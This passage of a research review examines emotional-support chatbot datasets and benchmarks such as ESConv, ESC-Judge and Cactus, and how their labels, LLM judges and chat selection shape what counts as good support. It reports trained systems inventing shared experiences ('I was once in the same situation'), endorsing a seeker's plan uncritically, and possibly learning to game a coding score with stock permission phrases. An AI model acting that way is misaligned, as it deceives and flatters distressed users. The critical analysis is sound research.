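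Leaving out insight was therefore sensible when crowdworkers were writing the conversations. It makes less sense as a permanent limit on systems trained on them, since a large language model may be better or worse at challenging people than a crowdworker with an hour or two of training. Developers can't use ESConv to find out, because it has no label for challenge, interpretation or immediacy, and its supporters weren't trained in them. Some supporters probably challenged seekers anyway, under a label such as Question, but a system can't learn this as a separate skill.

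Liu and colleagues' own example of a successful chat shows what is missing. The seeker is sad because a friend drinks almost round the clock and won't stop. The seeker considers cutting off contact for a while, and the system, trained on ESConv, calls this "a great idea" and says it would do the same. The seeker then says that the friend can buy his own drinks from now on, which means the seeker has been buying them. The seeker is tired of walking to the shop every day, and the neighbours think the seeker is an alcoholic. The system replies that it completely understands and was once in the same situation. The seeker says they feel better, and the conversation ends.

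A helper trained in Hill's full model might have said, "You've been trying to get him to stop, and you've also been buying his drink. How did that come about?" This reply is less comfortable to hear, but the answer could matter a good deal for both friends. None of ESConv's strategies describes this kind of reply. Liu and colleagues present the chat as better than one with an untrained system, which mostly talked about itself. It is better, but the trained system endorsed the seeker's plan after a few messages and missed the most important thing the seeker said.

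### The eight strategies

ESConv's supporters chose from seven strategies adapted from Hill's skills, plus a category for everything else. The table shows what share of the 14,855 supporter messages fell into each.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker describe the problem, preferably with open questions | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.9% |
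| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or does anything not covered elsewhere | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.1% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths, motivation and abilities, and encourages them | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 16.1% |
| Providing Suggestions | Suggests ways to change, without telling the seeker what to do | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" | 15.6% |
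| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion to express empathy | "I feel the same way!" | 9.4% |
| Reflection of Feelings | Puts the seeker's feelings into words | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | Research has found that sleep before an exam helps students do better | 6.1% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's point more briefly, so that they see it more clearly | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |

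Reflection and restatement, two of the main listening skills in Hill's exploration stage, make up 13.7% of messages, compared with 21.7% for suggestions and information. A system that copies these proportions will give advice more often than it reflects or restates what the seeker has said.

The labels describe what kind of message the supporter sent, and a bad message can get the same label as a good one. "Ring your sister tonight" and "Quit your job tonight" are both suggestions. "You've done your best" counts as affirmation even if the supporter doesn't know whether that's true. A system can therefore choose the right strategy at the right moment and still give poor support.

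### How the supporters learned the stages

Liu and colleagues trained their supporters with an online tutorial inspired by 7 Cups, a service on which trained volunteers listen to people's problems. The tutorial had eleven parts, one for each of the three stages and eight strategies. Each part included an excerpt from a sample conversation and a quiz question. In the tutorial, they also warned supporters that they might not be able to follow a fixed order and might have to adapt. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 (7.8%) passed.

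During the chat, supporters could send several messages in a row to use more than one strategy. They picked each strategy before writing, so the labels record what they meant to do, which an outsider could only guess. But having to choose reminded them of the framework each time. Someone who might simply have said "That's awful" first had to decide whether it was a reflection, a reassurance or something else. Other trained supporters later reviewed some of the labels, and the researchers corrected 139.

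The finished conversations roughly follow the theory. Supporters mostly ask questions early on and make more suggestions later, while comforting strategies such as affirmation stay at about the same level throughout. But the order of strategies varies a lot. The most common sequence of three (question, affirmation, question) makes up only about 2% of all such sequences.

The supporters had studied the stages, passed a test on them and used a menu based on them, so this order mainly shows that the training worked and is not evidence for the theory. Some of the order would probably appear without training, since most people ask what is wrong before they suggest a remedy. To find out whether the order helps seekers, researchers would have to randomly assign supporters to different orders, or to no framework, and compare how the seekers fared.

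The same problem arises when Liu and colleagues examine a system trained on the corpus. Its strategies follow nearly the same pattern over a conversation as the human supporters' did. They call this important evidence that models copy human choices of strategy "to achieve more effective" support. The resemblance shows that the system learned the pattern, but not whether the pattern is effective.

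### The original model comparison

Liu and colleagues also had people talk to their systems. They started with a small version of BlenderBot, a general-purpose chatbot, and trained it on ESConv, strategy labels included. They compared this system with three others:

- BlenderBot with no training on ESConv
- BlenderBot trained on the conversations without the strategy labels
- a version that picked its strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the corpus

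Each crowdworker talked to two of the systems in random order, then answered five questions about which was better. Each pairing had 100 conversations. The table shows how often people preferred the full system or the other one, and the rest were ties.

| Which system... | Against no ESConv training | Against training without strategies | Against random strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| was more fluent and understandable? | 71–24 | 52–35 | 53–35 |
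| explored your situation in more depth and helped more in identifying your problems? | 65–25 | 50–34 | 54–37 |
| comforted you more skilfully? | 75–20 | 54–34 | 47–39 |
| gave more helpful suggestions? | 72–21 | 47–39 | 48–27 |
| gave the emotional support you prefer overall? | 73–20 | 51–34 | 56–36 |

The full system won on every question, and by a wide margin against the untrained chatbot. But three of the five questions restate ESConv's stages of exploration, comforting and action, so a system trained on those stages has an advantage. No question covers whether the seeker understood themselves better afterwards, so insight is missing from both the test and the training. A supporter who simply keeps a grieving person company could also lose on the question about suggestions, even though comfort would be the better support under Cutrona and Russell's theory.

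The question about overall preference is less circular, because people could answer it by any standard they liked. The full system also won every comparison on this question, but its lead over the version trained without strategies is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%.

The comparison with random strategies is the paper's best evidence that timing matters. Both systems used the same strategies in about the same proportions, but at different times. People preferred the full system overall by 56 to 36, a difference significant at the 5% level. They also thought it was better at identifying problems and making suggestions, while its lead in comforting was small enough to be due to chance. This fits Hill's account fairly well. Kind words are welcome at most points in a conversation, but a suggestion is unlikely to help before the supporter knows what is wrong.

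However, random timing is a very weak baseline. A system that has to make a suggestion in reply to "Hello" will sound confused, and people did find the random version less fluent. The result shows that a strategy should fit what the seeker has just said, but not that exploration, comforting and action is a better order than another sensible one.

Modern language models can still get the timing wrong. *FiSMiness* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained one on ESConv to identify the seeker's emotion, choose one of the eight strategies and then reply. The paper includes a sample conversation with a seeker whose drinking has damaged their marriage, and shows how an ordinary language model would have replied at each point. The ordinary model restated the problem four times in a row, and three times asked whether its summary was right. Restating is a good way to check understanding, but by the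 fourth time the seeker might reasonably feel unheard.

### When a machine says it has been through the same thing

Self-disclosure makes up nearly a tenth of the supporters' messages. ESConv defines it as sharing "similar experiences that you have had" or emotions the supporter has in common with the seeker. A crowdworker who has lost a job can honestly say so to someone who has just lost theirs, but a system trained to imitate that worker will say the same thing despite never having had a job. This happened when the system told the seeker with the alcoholic friend that it had been in the same situation.

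People value this kind of message. In a 1988 study by Hill and colleagues, eight clients watched recordings of their therapy sessions and rated the helpfulness of each thing the therapist said. They rated self-disclosures the most helpful, while their therapists rated them the least helpful. One likely reason for the clients' ratings is that hearing from somebody who got through a similar problem is reassuring. A machine's invented story can only reassure in this way if the seeker believes it. If the seeker knows they are talking to a program, the story may sound silly or manipulative.

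A system could instead honestly say that many people who care for a heavy drinker end up buying the drink to keep the peace, which tells the seeker that they aren't alone. In ESConv's scheme this would probably count as Information. The system could also say that the situation might exhaust anyone, without claiming to have been in it.

Developers can't solve the problem by removing only the messages labelled Self-disclosure, because similar claims appear under other labels. Zhao and colleagues reprint an ESConv exchange in which the supporter tells a seeker who is afraid to leave a hated job, "I can feel your pain just by chatting with you," in a message labelled Reflection of Feelings. Their own system's reply to the seeker with the damaged marriage includes "I can feel your pain", labelled Others. A developer who wants a system to be honest about what it is would need to check the wording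 of every message.

### ESC-Judge puts insight back

Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, present a benchmark based on all three of Hill's original stages. They had GPT-4o draft scoring criteria from the chapters of Hill's textbook, then revised them and dropped those on which annotators disagreed too much. The result is a rubric with three criteria for each stage:

| Stage | Criteria |
|---|---|
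| Exploration | Empathic understanding; encouraging the seeker to express emotion; exploring thoughts and personal stories |
| Insight | Establishing trust; assessing whether the seeker is ready for insight; gentle challenges and interpretations |
| Action | Clarifying the change the seeker wants; making sure the seeker is ready and involved; brainstorming and weighing options |

The benchmark compares two systems by having each talk to the same simulated seeker, played by GPT-4o. Madani and Srihari created 25 of these characters, each with a problem, a life history and traits such as being defensive or easily reassured. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads both conversations and decides which is better on each criterion. It does this again with the order of the conversations swapped, and the result is a tie if its answer changes.

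For each stage, system A's score against system B is the average over the criteria:

S = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

Here w is 1 if the judge prefers A, 0 if it prefers B and ½ for a tie. The benchmark averages S over all 25 seekers, and A wins the stage if the average is above ½.

This rule gives challenging less weight than the name "insight" suggests. Suppose system A is warm and careful but never challenges anyone, while system B challenges people skilfully. If the judge prefers A on trust and readiness and B on challenges, A scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 and wins the insight stage. Hill regards trust and readiness as necessary preparation for insight, but A can win this stage without helping anyone reach insight.

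Madani and Srihari tested three language models, each with and without instructions based on Hill's guidelines. The versions with the instructions did better in all three stages, with the smallest margin in the action stage. This shows that the benchmark can detect whether a system follows Hill, but not whether following Hill is better for seekers, because the instructions and the scoring criteria come from the same theory. In one example, a system without the instructions gave lists of tips on balancing a PhD with family life, and the simulated seeker thanked it and saw value in the tips. The judge preferred the other system for exploration because it had asked more about the seeker's feelings. That judgment follows the rubric, but some busy parents would have preferred the tips.

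To check the judge, two PhD students compared 100 pairs of conversations on the same nine criteria. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with them in 86% of 28 cases for exploration, 85% of 27 for action and 83% of 29 for insight. Madani and Srihari call this human-level reliability, but with so few cases, a single different decision would change a figure by more than three percentage points.

Without the averaging, agreement on individual criteria was 88% for exploration, 74% for action and 73% for insight. It was highest for empathic understanding, at 91%. It was 76% for gentle challenges and interpretations, but only 58% for judging whether a seeker was ready for insight, where guessing would give about 50%. The low agreement on readiness is a serious weakness, since a good challenge depends so much on timing. Madani and Srihari also warn that the rubric may not penalize inappropriate self-disclosure,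 so a system might not lose points for inventing a troubled past.

### What research on human helpers shows

How much the absence of challenges from ESConv matters depends on how much they help people in therapy, and the research on this is small and rather messy. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviewed ten studies, covering 121 patients in total, that linked what therapists said in transcribed sessions to patients' symptoms or to the quality of the therapeutic relationship. Supportive and exploratory statements tended to go with better symptom outcomes, and challenging or controlling statements with worse ones.

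One of the studies used Hill's own coding system to analyze the therapy of six people with depression. Exploration skills, including reassurance, questions and reflection, were associated with improvement. Insight skills, including challenge, interpretation, immediacy and self-disclosure, were associated with less improvement. This suggests that Liu and colleagues lost little by dropping the first three, although ESConv kept self-disclosure.

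These correlations can be misleading, however, because therapists may challenge people more when the therapy isn't working. Another study in the review found that therapists were more supportive in sessions where their relationship with the patient was weaker. It seems more likely that the therapists noticed a problem and tried to fix it than that their support damaged the relationship. A study of psychoanalysis, meanwhile, found good results from interpretation and from addressing patients' defences. Kadur and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer about which statements help, and that researchers need to look at more specific situations.

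Counting skills also doesn't measure how well the therapist used them, and one good challenge may help more than ten clumsy ones. When Hill's group analysed a single therapy case in 2022, they found that clear, empathic challenges made the client more open when the relationship was strong. Poorer challenges, made when the client was already defensive, increased that defensiveness.

The evidence is better for affirmation. Paquin and Keefe (2024), in *A First Year Doctoral Student's Introduction to Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*, summarise a 2023 review co-written by Hill that found affirmation and validation "demonstrably effective". Results for several other basic skills, including questions, reflections and advice, were mixed. This is encouraging for ESConv, where affirmation and reassurance is the most common strategy after questions and the catch-all category. But the system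 that praised the idea of dropping a friend was approving of a plan, which is different from affirming a person's strengths.

Avoiding difficult conversations can also do harm. Paquin and Keefe discuss cognitive restructuring, a cognitive behavioural therapy technique in which the therapist questions a client's beliefs. It generally improves outcomes, but can badly damage the relationship if done poorly. In one study, therapists used fewer cognitive techniques with Black clients than with white ones, possibly because they feared causing offence. If so, their caution may have kept those clients from getting effective help. A support system that never questions its users' beliefs could keep all of them from getting effective help too.

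It also matters who judges whether a helper used a skill well. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* reports that judges' ratings of helping skills did not correlate with those of the people who received the help, and argues that clients' perceptions best predict whether therapy works. ESC-Judge relies on the ratings of two PhD students who read the conversations afterwards. Even if the LLM judge agreed with the students every time, a real seeker might disagree with both about which system was better.

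## Support as counselling technique, and one reply coded under six schemes

ESConv borrows from a counselling model but leaves out the skills that need professional training. Other projects take a whole school of therapy as their standard and score supporters on how well they follow its technique. This gives them a long-established practice to draw on. But the schools disagree about what a helper should do, so a reply that is good technique in one can be a mistake in another.

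### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing has an unusually exact scoring system, partly because researchers who ran clinical trials needed to know whether counsellors were really doing it. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask a coder to listen to a random 20 minutes of a session. The coder rates the counsellor from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, drawing out the client's own reasons to change, and not dwelling on reasons against it. The coder also counts these behaviours:

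| Behaviour | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | "It's important to you to be a good parent" | Consistent |
| Seeking Collaboration | "How can I help you with this?" | Consistent |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | "This is really your life and your path" | Consistent |
| Persuade | "I would recommend that you always wear a bike helmet" | Inconsistent |
| Confront | "Think of your kids, for crying out loud" | Inconsistent |
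| Persuade with Permission | Recommending nicotine gum after the client agrees to hear about ways to quit | Neutral |
| Simple or complex reflection | "You're furious about this"; "This is the last straw for you" | Neutral, but used in ratios |
| Question; Giving Information | "What have you already been told about drinking during pregnancy?" | Neutral |

Advice counts as permitted if the client asked for it, if the counsellor asked permission first, or if the wording leaves the client free to ignore it. Otherwise it is coded as Persuade, even if it is sensible.

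Coders give no code to expressions of sympathy such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking," and they must not confuse empathy with warmth. Praise has to be about something specific to count, so "You did great!" gets no code either. Coders usually stop counting affirmations after two or three, so a chatbot that compliments its users in every message would soon stop getting credit for them.

To count as good, a counsellor should offer two reflections for every question. Moyers and colleagues say this threshold is based on expert opinion and that they have no data to validate it. Researchers now apply the same ratings and counts to chatbots, as in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026).

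### Do professionals follow the technique?

Welivita and Pu (2022), in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, compared professional counsellors with online peers, using 1,000 answers by therapists on the website CounselChat and 1,000 conversations from Reddit forums such as r/depression. Twelve trained counsellors labelled each sentence with one of 15 codes, most of them from older and newer versions of the manual. The table shows some results as shares of all labelled sentences.

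| | Counsellors | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Advice without permission | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| Advice with permission | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Reflections | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| Questions | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Sympathy ("Support") | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Affirmation | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Confrontation | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Self-disclosure | 1.8% | 16.9% |

Welivita and Pu report that counsellors asked more questions and offered more reflections than peers, and recommend adding both to peer data before training chatbots on it. But they compare raw counts, and the counsellors wrote about a third more sentences than the peers. Questions and reflections made up a slightly smaller share of what the counsellors wrote than of what the peers wrote.

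The counsellors also broke the rule about advice most of the time, giving 77% of their advice without permission, compared with 93% for peers. The total for all inconsistent behaviours, including orders and warnings, was almost the same in both groups, at 21.6% for counsellors and 21.3% for peers.

Which group looks better on consistent behaviour depends on the version of the code. Peers lead by 20.9% to 14.7% under Welivita and Pu's scheme, which counts sympathy and permitted advice as consistent. Without sympathy, which the 2015 manual leaves uncoded, counsellors lead by 10.4% to 9.5%. Without permitted advice, which the manual treats as neutral, peers lead again, by 8.6% to 6.0%. (The scheme has no label for Seeking Collaboration, so even this last comparison doesn't fully follow the manual.)

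This does not mean the therapists were bad at their jobs. On CounselChat they answer strangers' questions in public and have little chance to ask permission before giving advice. Many of these strangers presumably wanted advice, and a direct request counts as permission. The annotators also often confused advice given with permission and advice given without it, and at first they agreed on only 41% of all sentences. Judges settled most of the rest, usually by choosing one of the two labels already given.

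### Cognitive behavioural therapy, written by language models

Cognitive behavioural therapy has a similar checklist, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. *Cactus* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses six of its questions, each scored from 0 to 6. Three cover general counselling: understanding the client, maintaining a good relationship, and setting goals together. The other three cover guided discovery (asking questions that help clients reach their own insights), focus on the key thoughts or behaviours, and a coherent strategy for change.

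GPT-4o wrote both the counsellor's and the client's side of the 31,577 Cactus conversations, starting from negative thoughts that crowdworkers had supplied, such as "I'm such a useless social person". Before each session, the simulated counsellor received the negative thought and a healthier replacement, then planned how to lead the client from one to the other. A real therapist first has to work out what the client's negative thought is, and may discover that it is true.

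The researchers kept the 86% of conversations that averaged at least 5 on the six questions, trained a model on them, and had GPT-4o score the model on the same questions. It beat a model trained on material from real counselling, scoring 4.40 against 2.90 on guided discovery. This shows that the model learned to do well on the questions used to select its training data.

Three psychologists on the team also compared the two models. They preferred the Cactus model because the other seemed preachy, but they found the Cactus model's questions superficial and thought both models fell short of professional standards in some respects. Across 100 conversations, GPT-4o's ranking agreed fairly well with the experts' on skills specific to the therapy (a correlation of 0.65) but poorly on general counselling skills (0.19). A model may therefore be better at judging whether a counsellor used the technique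 than whether the counsellor worked well with the client.

Human experts had a larger part in making *DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Psychology graduate students labelled 53 transcripts of therapy sessions, mostly training material, with 14 strategies, including setting an agenda, working with automatic thoughts and assigning homework. A language model used the labelled transcripts as examples to write 540 sessions, five for each of 108 cases. Experts then reviewed and edited the results, keeping about 73% of the segments. With five sessions, a client can try something at home and report back, which isn't possible in a single chat.

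Experts may also check only a small part of a dataset. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write most of its 6,425 dialogues and GPT-4o to filter them. Three mental health professionals rated 130 of the dialogues, about 2%, and their average ratings ranged from 4.83 to 4.96 out of 5.

Invented clients may make the technique look easy. Qi and Inaba (2026) found in *CounselTraj* that clients in synthetic corpora, including Cactus, tend to disclose a lot at once and cooperate too readily. A counsellor can ask a standard question and immediately get the kind of answer it is meant to draw out.

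### Where the schools conflict

The schools disagree most about advice. Liu and colleagues treat suggestions as part of effective support and warn that comfort alone may not be enough. A motivational interviewing coder would probably mark their example about taking a few deep breaths as Persuade unless the seeker had asked for ideas.

Both positions make sense for the people their authors had in mind. Advice can backfire with a drinker who is unsure about stopping, but someone panicking about an exam may be glad of a breathing exercise. Whether unrequested advice is good support depends on whether the seeker is ambivalent about changing, and a rule that treats all such advice alike leaves this out.

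Rogers, who distrusted any steering, would also object to motivational interviewing, because it guides people towards a chosen change. A counsellor who listens without directing is rated low on drawing out the client's reasons to change, although Moyers and colleagues add that such a session "may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate". The counsellor in Cactus steers even more, starting with a view of what the client ought to think before the client speaks.

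The schools also disagree about guessing at unspoken feelings. To get the top empathy rating in motivational interviewing, a counsellor has to grasp what the client means but hasn't yet said. The psychologists who worked on Cactus advise counsellors not to go beyond what the client has expressed. EPITOME is closer to motivational interviewing here, because it gives full marks for naming an inferred feeling.

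Using one set of criteria for every school doesn't remove the conflict. *CPsyCoun* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn 3,134 Chinese counselling reports, from seven schools of therapy, into dialogues, and scored them all on comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. In a baseline version, professionalism averaged 2.45 for cognitive behavioural dialogues and 2.15 for humanistic ones, the tradition Rogers belongs to. The humanistic dialogues may be worse, or a judge could be mistaking a Rogerian's listening for a lack of skill because it shows less visible technique.

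### One reply, six verdicts

Suppose a seeker has spent 15 minutes telling a supporter about a bad day at work. She then writes, "My manager tore into me over a late report in front of the whole team, and I shouted back. Everyone went quiet. They all think I'm incompetent now, and I feel sick about going in tomorrow."

The supporter replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds humiliating. Anyone would be dreading tomorrow after that. Email your manager tonight and ask to talk before work starts."

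The EPITOME and motivational interviewing codes in the table below follow fairly directly from their definitions. The others are estimates, and two careful raters could differ by about a point. The cognitive behavioural checklist is designed for a whole session, so it is poorly suited to rating one reply.

| Scheme | The two sympathetic sentences | The advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues' empathy rating | Show understanding of her feelings | Probably makes little difference | About 4 out of 5 |
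| EPITOME | 2 for emotional reactions, 2 for interpretations | Earns nothing | 4 out of 6 |
| ESConv | Reflection of Feelings, then Affirmation and Reassurance | Providing Suggestions, which suits this late stage | Follows the framework |
| Motivational interviewing | One reflection; the sympathy has no code | Persuade | No consistent behaviours, one inconsistent |
| Burleson's person-centredness | Name her feelings and treat them as reasonable | Moves on without inviting her to say more | Moderate to high |
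| Cognitive behavioural checklist | Some credit for understanding and relationship | Leaves "They all think I'm incompetent" unexamined | About 2 out of 6 on average |

All six schemes give some credit for "that sounds humiliating", which shows the seeker that the supporter understands what was so bad about the row. The schemes differ on the advice, which completes the support in ESConv, counts as a fault in motivational interviewing and doesn't affect the EPITOME score. On the cognitive behavioural checklist, the bigger problem is that the supporter didn't question the seeker's belief that all her colleagues have written her off, when her only evidence is that they went quiet.

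Rewriting only the last sentence changes several of these scores. In version A, the supporter writes, "It's up to you, but you could email your manager tonight and ask to talk before work starts." In version B, the supporter drops the advice and asks, "What did you notice that makes you think they've all decided you're incompetent?"

| Scheme | Version A: optional advice | Version B: a question |
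|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues' empathy rating | About the same | About the same, or lower if it sounds doubtful |
| EPITOME | Still 4 | Rises to 6 |
| ESConv | Still Providing Suggestions | Question; goes back to exploration |
| Motivational interviewing | One consistent behaviour, none inconsistent | None of either, plus one neutral question |
| Burleson's person-centredness | About the same | Higher, if she takes it as interest |
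| Cognitive behavioural checklist | Slightly higher for setting goals together | Much higher for guided discovery and focus |

Version A gives the same advice, but its extra words change the motivational interviewing code from a fault to a credit. Those words matter because they make it easier for the seeker to say no, but they are also easy to add automatically. Welivita and Pu plan to build software that rewrites unpermitted advice as permitted advice, and a system trained on a score that rewards this wording could learn to put "It's up to you, but" in front of everything. A human coder could still lower the partnership rating if the supporter kept pushing.

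Version B scores best on EPITOME and the cognitive behavioural checklist, but it gives the seeker no plan for the morning, and she might hear it as accusing her of exaggerating. Coders in motivational interviewing count "You have no concerns whatsoever about your drinking?" as Confront, but they rely on tone of voice to judge such replies, and a text chat has none.

She may well be better off sleeping on it than emailing a manager she has just shouted at. EPITOME, ESConv's labels and the motivational interviewing codes don't measure whether advice is wise, so they can't show whether waiting is better.

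### Friend, peer or counsellor

These verdicts arguably don't conflict, because the schemes are for different settings. A friend can say "email your manager tonight" without asking permission, and asking would be odd. A counsellor helping someone decide whether to stop drinking has good reason to be more careful.

This is a strong reply, and many of the original papers do name a setting. EPITOME is meant for peer-support forums, and ESConv for the kind of help a friend or relative gives. Lee, Kim and colleagues intend Cactus for mild depression and anxiety, and say systems trained on it should work under professional supervision. Moyers and colleagues say their code is of limited value when no specific behaviour needs to change or when the counsellor doesn't want to push the client in any direction. By that standard, it suits the row at work only if the aim is to get the seeker to do something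 in particular, such as talk to her manager.

The schemes become a problem when later researchers use them in other settings. Welivita and Pu apply a code for professional counselling to what strangers write on Reddit and recommend rewriting the peers' advice to fit it. *ESC-Skills* (2026) treats 910 ESConv chats as examples of successful support and extracts reusable skills from them. Skills that worked between two crowdworkers may not suit a counselling service, yet even Liu and colleagues list mental health support and customer service among the settings for such systems.

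Albrecht, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) instead built the scheme in *OnCoCo 1.0* around a setting, online counselling. They argue that codes based on motivational interviewing are too narrow for this setting, where counsellors mix methods and have only text to work with. They also treat counselling as social support, distinct from medical therapy. Their 38 categories for counsellors' messages include motivation, factual explanations and suggestions to seek help from family or friends. The categories describe what a counsellor did but don't show which of them would suit a particular client.

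Specifying the setting doesn't resolve every disagreement either. A Rogerian and a cognitive behavioural therapist could see the same client in the same clinic and still disagree about version B. People also use a general-purpose chatbot as a friend one day and a counsellor the next, often without saying which they want.

Benchmark designers could address some of this by stating in each test case who the supporter is supposed to be and what the seeker wants from the conversation. Where the seeker hasn't said, the supporter could ask, "Do you want to work out what to do tomorrow, or just talk about it for a bit?" A coder in motivational interviewing would probably count this as Seeking Collaboration, and it would earn credit on the cognitive behavioural checklist for setting goals together. In ESConv it is a Question, so a system that asked it this late in the conversation could lose marks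 if the recorded supporter had gone straight to a suggestion.

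## Support as feeling better when the chat ends

The counselling schemes evaluate only the supporter. One of ESConv's strengths is that Liu and colleagues also had seekers rate the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after each chat. They call a conversation effective if this rating is lower by the end. They then restate this "more concretely", saying the supporter has to work out what the problem is, comfort the seeker and offer suggestions or solutions.

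The first half of this definition describes an outcome, how the seeker feels, but the second half replaces it with things the supporter does, namely identifying, comforting and suggesting. A supporter might do all three well for someone whose father died last week and leave them just as sad. A lonely seeker might also cheer up after 20 minutes of small talk, without any of the three. The definition rests on the assumption that these steps make people feel better, which is a question for research.

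### How Liu and colleagues chose the chats

Crowdworkers produced 2,472 chats. Liu and colleagues removed chats that the seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. A program then checked these against five criteria and kept 1,053.

| What the program checked | Where the figure came from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the seeker's emotion intensity | Seeker's ratings before and after | At least 1 point |
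| Supporter's understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings | Seeker's rating | At least 3 out of 5 |
| Relevance of the supporter's messages | Seeker's rating | At least 4 out of 5 |
| Average length of the supporter's messages | Word count | At least 8 |
| Average length of the seeker's messages | Word count | At least 6 |

The paper gives two versions of the pass rule. The main text requires a fall in intensity and two of the three criteria on understanding, relevance and length. The appendix treats the fall as one of four criteria and requires a chat to meet three of them, so a chat can pass even if the seeker feels no better. The paper probably used the appendix rule, because it describes 130 chats that passed without improvement.

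To set the thresholds, the researchers had three trained annotators judge whether each of 100 chats gave effective support, then looked for thresholds that matched those judgments. The ones they chose agreed with the annotators fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Requiring a fall of two points instead of one lowered agreement to 0.52, so the annotators apparently approved of some chats in which the seeker felt only a little better.

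In the chats that passed, average intensity fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after. Liu and colleagues write that this "demonstrates the effectiveness of the emotional support", but they had selected these chats partly because intensity fell.

They also revised the intensity scores of 92% (about 120) of the 130 chats that passed without improvement. They explain that most of these seekers had misread the scale and given a high number because they felt good. This is plausible, because a seeker who gives five stars throughout and then reports a distress level of 5 has probably made a mistake, and the team looked at the stars and the seekers' written comments before changing any scores.

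However, the team describes re-checking only the chats that showed no improvement, and the same mistake can also hide a bad result. A seeker who starts at 4, ends up feeling worse and enters 2 to mean "low mood" will seem to have improved by two points. Correcting only the errors that hide improvement makes the average look better. The revised chats are about 11% of the corpus. If the team changed each one by three points, and if the published averages include the changes, the revisions account for about 0.34 of the 1.90-point fall.

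### How selection can create an effect

Suppose a third of seekers end a chat one point less distressed, a third stay the same and a third end up one point more distressed. The average fall in distress is (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0. If researchers keep only the chats in which the seeker improved, the average fall becomes 1, and the support looks helpful even though it has no effect on average.

The bias in ESConv is smaller than in the example, where the filter removes two-thirds of the chats. Liu and colleagues' program removed 289 of 1,342 chats (22%), some of them presumably for short or irrelevant messages. A chat could also pass even if the person seeking support felt no better. If the published ratings are correct, the table shows how the average would change under different assumptions about the missing chats.

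| Chats included | Assumption about the missing chats | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,053 that passed | None | 1.90 |
| All 1,342 that the program checked | No change in the 289 rejected | 1.49 |
| All 1,342 that the program checked | Intensity rose by one point in the 289 rejected | 1.28 |
| All 2,472 collected | No change in any of the 1,419 removed | 0.81 |

The program's filter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. The last row is very pessimistic, since some seekers must have left because of a lost connection or an interruption at home. But people also leave when a chat isn't helping, and the published figures don't show how many left for that reason.

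The rejected chats would help answer this. A copy of the project's README, CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), lists only one corpus file, but the team may have released the rejected chats elsewhere.

### What a comparison group would add

Even with every chat included, a fall in intensity wouldn't show that the supporter caused it. Seekers' first ratings averaged 4.04 out of 5, so they had much more room to fall than to rise. Strong feelings also tend to ease with time, and the average chat lasted 23 minutes. About a quarter of the seekers described a past problem, so their first ratings may have partly reflected how they remembered feeling.

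The software may also have influenced the ratings. After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker saw the question "Do those messages help you feel better?", which made it fairly obvious what answer the researchers hoped for.

A comparison group would address much of this. Researchers could randomly assign some seekers to wait for 23 minutes, or to write about their problem alone, and ask everyone for the same ratings before and after. If intensity fell by 1.9 points with a supporter and 1.2 without one, the supporter would account for 0.7 points of the drop.

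Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, included a group that received no support. They had 115 people, most of them students, write for 15 minutes about a stressful event. Some wrote about their deepest emotions, and others about the event's consequences and what they could learn from it. Participants then got a comforting message, a message about learning from the experience, or no message. The researchers had written the messages in advance but presented them as coming from another participant.

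People liked the comforting message, but it reduced their distress no more than silence did. The message about learning did reduce distress, but only among people who had written about their emotions. Batenburg and Das had expected this group to benefit most from comfort.

A single stock message doesn't represent a conversation well, because it can't respond to what the person wrote. The message about learning also included praise ("I admire the way you dealt with this situation"), which may have helped as much as the lesson. But the comforting message would have looked like a success if the researchers had only asked people whether they liked it.

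### Mood when nobody selects for improvement

AttuneBench gives some idea of how mood changes in conversations that researchers did not select for ending well. Lubrano and colleagues had participants rate 20 feelings from 1 to 7 before and after each conversation, using the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire. Ten are positive, such as "inspired", and ten are negative, such as "upset". The researchers totaled the positive and negative ratings separately and counted a change of at least five points in a total as a shift.

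At least one in five of the 200 conversations left the participant feeling worse in some way. Mood stayed stable in 78, became more positive in 71 and became more negative in 40. In the other 11, participants ended up with more positive feelings and more negative ones.

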